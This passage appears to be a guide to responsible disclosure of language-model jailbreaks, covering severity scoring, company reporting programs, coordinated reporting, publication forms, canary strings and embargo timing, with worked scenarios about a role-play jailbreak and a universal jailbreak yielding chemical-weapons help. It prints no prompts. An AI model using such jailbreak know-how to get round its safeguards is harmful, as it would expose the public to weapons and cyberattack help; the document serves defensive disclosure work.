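If a jailbreak is only a variation on a known technique, whoever finds it can report it without publishing a paper. Publishing the prompt would teach defenders little, because a language model can write a thousand variations from one example, as the models in the rapid response study did. Deciding whether to publish a new kind of technique is harder, because defenders have more to learn from it but fewer attackers will already have it.

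### How much harm it unlocks

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
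- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the jailbreak works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if the maker doesn't expect to have a fix soon or if the model has revealed a dangerous unknown flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to use it is.

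Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would give an attacker nothing and be rated level 0. As SecurityBrief New Zealand summarizes the framework, a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack needs.

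A severity level can therefore go out of date. A finder who withholds a jailbreak because of its severity should reassess it after a few months, since other public models may by then do the same task without a jailbreak. The finder can roughly check this alone by giving the task to other public models and ordinary security tools. If they do it as well as the jailbroken model, the capability gain is close to zero.

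Publishing a confidential jailbreak raises its severity score, because its mark for discoverability goes from 0 to the maximum. A jailbreak that is very easy to find also gets the maximum, even if it has been kept secret.

This is a sensible way to measure the harm of publishing, but it could reward careless disclosure. If a maker fixes the most severe jailbreaks first, a finder who tells only the maker may wait longer for a fix than one who posts on X. A finder can reduce this problem by giving the maker a planned publication date with the report.

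The companies developing the scale also have an interest in how it works. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity collaboration. These companies sell or host AI models. Anthropic had also recently had to shut off Fable 5 over a jailbreak it considered minor. The zero rule would put that jailbreak at or near level 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

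The zero rule can still be right, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason to shut down a model. But the result depends on which tools the reviewer compares the jailbreak with, and a company that grades its own model has a reason to choose a favorable comparison. Somebody outside the company should be able to repeat the comparison.

The draft covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want companies to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks. For chemical and biological weapons, a finder may need an expert to judge the capability gain, and should probably assume detailed answers are dangerous until an expert has seen them.

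### Whether makers can fix it, and which ones

A finder usually cannot tell in advance whether a maker can block a technique in days or must wait for a new model. The maker may know, and the finder can check the maker's answer by trying close variations of the prompt after the fix. If the fix blocks only the original wording, publishing the prompt would still give attackers a good starting point.

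Testing whether a jailbreak also works on other companies' models carries some legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that asking a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. Legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers and build shared reporting systems.

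Companies that receive a report don't pass it on to other affected companies by default, so the finder has to tell each one separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers didn't know about the existing channels and that the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that filling in all the forms for a flaw that affects a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

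### Which companies take reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found large differences between five leading companies as of August 2026. "Weapons" in the table means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Does it take jailbreak reports? | May the finder publish? | Who grades severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for weapons, from accepted applicants | Only with OpenAI's consent | OpenAI, using unpublished criteria |
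| Anthropic (weapons) | Yes, from accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Anthropic, using unpublished criteria |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Yes, for Fable 5, from anyone, unpaid | Yes, after agreeing on timing | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
| Google | Not in its reward program; users can flag individual answers | No program, so no terms | No program |
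| Meta | No | No program, so no terms | No program |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Not in its reward program; it gives an email address | No program, so no terms | No program |

Users who send feedback through Google's buttons get no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens to it. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content but warns that completing it does not guarantee action.

Longpre and colleagues found that 9 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organizations, although only 3 accepted anonymous reports. But the Anthropic program and one of the two OpenAI programs in the survey were for ordinary security vulnerabilities, so someone who finds a jailbreak can't assume that the same terms apply.

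Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. If someone publishes a working jailbreak before the company fixes it, others could use it to do serious harm. The jailbroken model's answers may also contain instructions for a weapon, which would still be unsafe to publish after the jailbreak is blocked. Anthropic has argued that paid, legitimate channels also matter, because without them a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

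These reasons justify keeping prompts and answers secret, possibly for a long time, but they don't justify stopping a finder from saying after a fix that a jailbreak existed, or from warning another affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let finders tell governments and other affected companies at any time.

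They attribute Anthropic's more open program for cyberattacks to outside pressure after the US government's action over Fable 5, not to any difference in risk. Another possible explanation is that software makers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, while a recipe for a chemical weapon has no equivalent fix. That could justify stricter rules for prompts and answers about weapons, but not a ban on mentioning jailbreaks that no longer work.

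They also suggest that some companies ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help prove that a developer was negligent. This gives companies a motive to ignore reports, but it is not evidence that any particular company did so for that reason. A company could also fail to respond because its safety team is small.

Strict agreements also discourage people from reporting. After OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their finding. One said the work matched their interests but signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled people stay away, but those who do have one less reason not to publish what they find.

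More money has become available to finders since August. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported on a contest offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. In November, OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty program to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Larger payments may attract more finders, but they don't give anyone the right to publish or to warn another company. A finder who wants to do either should read the terms before submitting.

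### Reporting to several makers at once

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement that already lets members share information with each other, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it more and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member cannot assume that the others will hear about it.

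FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that researchers released in July 2026, is meant to solve this from the finder's side. The finder answers at least six questions, and the tool prepares one standard report for every affected developer, coordination center and incident database. It also collects details that developers need and other forms often leave out, such as the model's version and how the finder accessed it. At launch, the tool could deliver reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, but finders could download their reports and send them to others.

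One of its routes sends reports to CERT/CC, the US coordination center for software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, says experts there will review the reports and arrange disclosure with affected makers if a report warrants it. Finders get an experienced intermediary, although CERT/CC's involvement does not oblige a maker to fix anything.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish and get credit. It would also pay finders from a fund supported by the companies, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. Myers, writing for Stanford University, had earlier described talks about testing a similar "Disclosure Coordination Center"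 for AI flaws.

The public record of repair times might be the most useful part of a clearing house. It would give makers a reason to act on private reports, which they can now ignore without anyone noticing, and finders would have less need to publish to create pressure. But the clearing house would also hold many of the most dangerous working jailbreaks in one place, so a single theft could do more damage than any one publication. It would need to give each recipient only the details necessary for a fix, and to pay finders without becoming reluctant to criticize its funders.

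In August 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a draft framework for reporting and jointly analyzing security incidents that involve AI agents (Mboizi, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*). The framework is mainly for learning from breaches after they happen, whereas a jailbreak report ideally arrives before anyone has used the jailbreak to cause harm.

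### What form to publish

The least revealing option is to publish only that a jailbreak exists. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks before release, often within hours. Customers and governments can use that information without seeing a prompt. It also corrects a false impression they might get from the FAR.AI test, which found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol.

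A general description also explains what kind of technique worked, on which models and how often. It lets other researchers look for the same weakness and lets makers who missed the private report check their own models. In 2026 the finder of one universal jailbreak published such a description, gave the prompt only to affected makers, and reported that some fixed the flaw while others released new models without fixing it. Withholding a prompt therefore does not guarantee a repair, but publishing the results lets others see when a flaw has not been fixed.

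A description can still reveal too much. If a jailbreak combines several known techniques, a skilled reader or an AI agent may be able to rebuild it from a list of them. Before publishing, the finder could give the draft to someone who hasn't seen the prompt and ask them to recreate the prompt with a model's help. If they succeed in an afternoon, the draft is close to a working prompt and the finder should treat it as one.

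Defenders who train classifiers, such as Sangfor, also need jailbreak examples. A gated dataset can supply these without giving them to everyone, because recipients have to identify themselves and agree not to pass the data on.

A single leak makes a gated dataset public. If each of 10 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance that at least one will is about 10%. With 100 recipients, it is about 63%. Gating therefore works best for a small group and for a limited time, and the finder should not include anything that would be disastrous if it leaked.

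An open jailbreak corpus is available to every defender, including small companies and independent researchers whom a gatekeeper might turn away. Other people can check the finder's results and compare defenses on the same prompts. But attackers get the same material, and developers may scrape it into their training data. An open corpus makes most sense for old jailbreaks that the major makers already block. Whoever compiles it can remove the models' answers, which may contain dangerous facts, and replace harmful requests with a placeholder. The placeholder also makes later models less likely to learn to recognize the requests from a safety test.

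### Keeping published text out of training data

A canary string is a long random code that an author puts in a document so that developers can find the document and remove it from their training data. If every file in a jailbreak corpus contains the same string, a developer can exclude the corpus by searching for that string instead of trying to recognize thousands of different jailbreaks. The string can also help show what a model was trained on. If a model completes the string after seeing the beginning, it has probably trained on text that contained it.

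Canary strings work only if developers look for them and people who copy the text keep them. Someone who posts one jailbreak from the corpus on a forum will probably leave the string out. Even if a model can't reproduce the string, the corpus may have been in its training data, because models don't memorize most of their training text.

A website can also ask automated programs not to collect its pages, usually in a file called robots.txt. Programs can ignore the request, and it has no effect on copies that someone collected earlier or posted elsewhere. Requiring a login is stronger, and so is putting the corpus in an encrypted file with the password nearby, since a program that collects web pages in bulk is unlikely to open it. A human attacker can still open the file easily, so encryption with a public password only helps keep the corpus out of training data.

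Copying is the main problem for all of these methods. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, each copy posted as a comment has about a 4% chance of reaching open training data. If people repost a jailbreak 50 times without its canary string, we would expect about two copies to get through, with about an 87% chance that at least one does. This assumes that the copies are independent and that the rate applies to jailbreaks.

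None of this prevents a model from finding the text through a search tool. A site may be able to block search crawlers as well as training-data crawlers, but that also makes the page harder for people to find. Whoever found the technique has to decide whether the text should be easy to find.

Despite these gaps, the methods are worth using because they take the finder very little effort. A developer who wants the examples for safety training can still seek them out. The evidence that jailbreaks harden a model during pretraining is weak, so keeping a corpus out of bulk web data probably gives up little benefit. The methods matter less for a short general description, which contains no finished prompts and which a developer may have good reason to let a model learn from.

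### When to publish

The finder should propose a publication date in the first report to the maker. An open-ended promise to wait removes the pressure on the maker, but an unexplained deadline may be too short for a real fix. A classifier fix often takes days, while a new defense can take months. For a hosted model, a reasonable starting point is a deadline of about 30 days, with an extension if the maker shows progress.

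Embargoes on software flaws are getting shorter too. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with severe flaws that its Claude models find, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. The policy does not cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

When a jailbreak affects several makers' models, the slowest maker should not be able to delay publication indefinitely. Suppose four makers block a jailbreak within three weeks and a fifth never replies. The finder could publish a general description at the deadline but still withhold the prompt, since releasing the prompt would expose the fifth maker's users without telling the other four makers anything new.

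Researchers can also release different parts of a finding at different times. They can immediately tell governments that a dangerous jailbreak exists, publish a description after the fix, and release examples much later or not at all.

### A narrow jailbreak on one hosted model

Suppose a finder uses a familiar role-play technique to make one company's hosted model write code that exploits a well-known software flaw. Three other public models write equally good code when asked directly, and the jailbreak does not work on any other model the finder tries.

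The technique is not new, so a paper about it would teach researchers little. The technique gives attackers nothing they could not already get, so it would be at level 0 on Anthropic's scale. The company can probably block the technique with a classifier, though this may also block some harmless programming work. The finder should report it privately and propose a date about 30 days away.

The break-even rule shows why waiting is worthwhile even though the harm is small. Suppose two people a day already use the jailbreak and the company would block it 10 days after a private report, which gives 20 uses. If the finder publishes the prompt immediately, perhaps 20 people a day use it and the company hurries to block it in 5 days, which gives 100 uses. But if the company would ignore a private report for 200 days, keeping quiet would lead to 400 uses, so publishing would be better.

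The finder doesn't know at the start which kind of company this is, but can find out easily by reporting the flaw privately. If the company fixes the flaw, the finder can publish whatever is useful, including the prompt. If the company hasn't replied by the deadline, publishing the prompt is defensible because it gives attackers no new capability. But if the finder has discovered that the jailbreak also helps with attacks that no other public model can carry out, the finder should publish only a description, even if the company never replies.

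### A universal jailbreak that also works on open-weight models

Suppose a finder has one prompt that gets detailed help with chemical weapons from three companies' hosted models and two open-weight models. The finder should stop collecting answers once there is enough evidence that the jailbreak works, and should remove the dangerous details from any report that more than a few people will see.

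All three companies need to know at about the same time, because a fix or a leak at one could reveal the technique to people who would use it on the others. A finder who first signs a confidentiality agreement with one company may be unsure whether they can still warn the other two. It is safer to get written permission to warn them before signing, or to contact all three outside the bounty programs, even if that means giving up a payment. CERT/CC and a government AI safety institute can help reach companies that have no proper channel for reports.

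Publication cannot wait until every copy of the open-weight models is fixed, because that will never happen. Their developers should still get the report so that they can improve later versions, and so should the cloud companies that host the models. Most of the added risk from publication comes from the three companies' hosted models, especially if those are more capable or better protected than the open-weight ones.

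Once the three companies have blocked the prompt and its close variations, the finder can publish a general description, the success rates and how long each company took. The prompt and the answers should stay private. Other hosted models may still be vulnerable, and attackers could use the prompt to search for a version that the new safeguards miss. Companies that train classifiers can get examples through a small gated dataset, with the harmful requests and answers removed.

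If one of the three companies does nothing, the finder must decide whether to name it. Naming the company shows attackers where to look, but customers and regulators can't put pressure on a company they can't identify. Naming it adds little risk if its safeguards are already publicly known to be weak, as with the two weaker models in the FAR.AI test. If it has a reputation for strong safeguards, the finder should first ask a government institute to confirm the result and contact the company. If that fails too, the finder can publish the company's name and say that it has not fixed the flaw, but should not reveal the kind of technique, because that might be enough for someone else to find the prompt.
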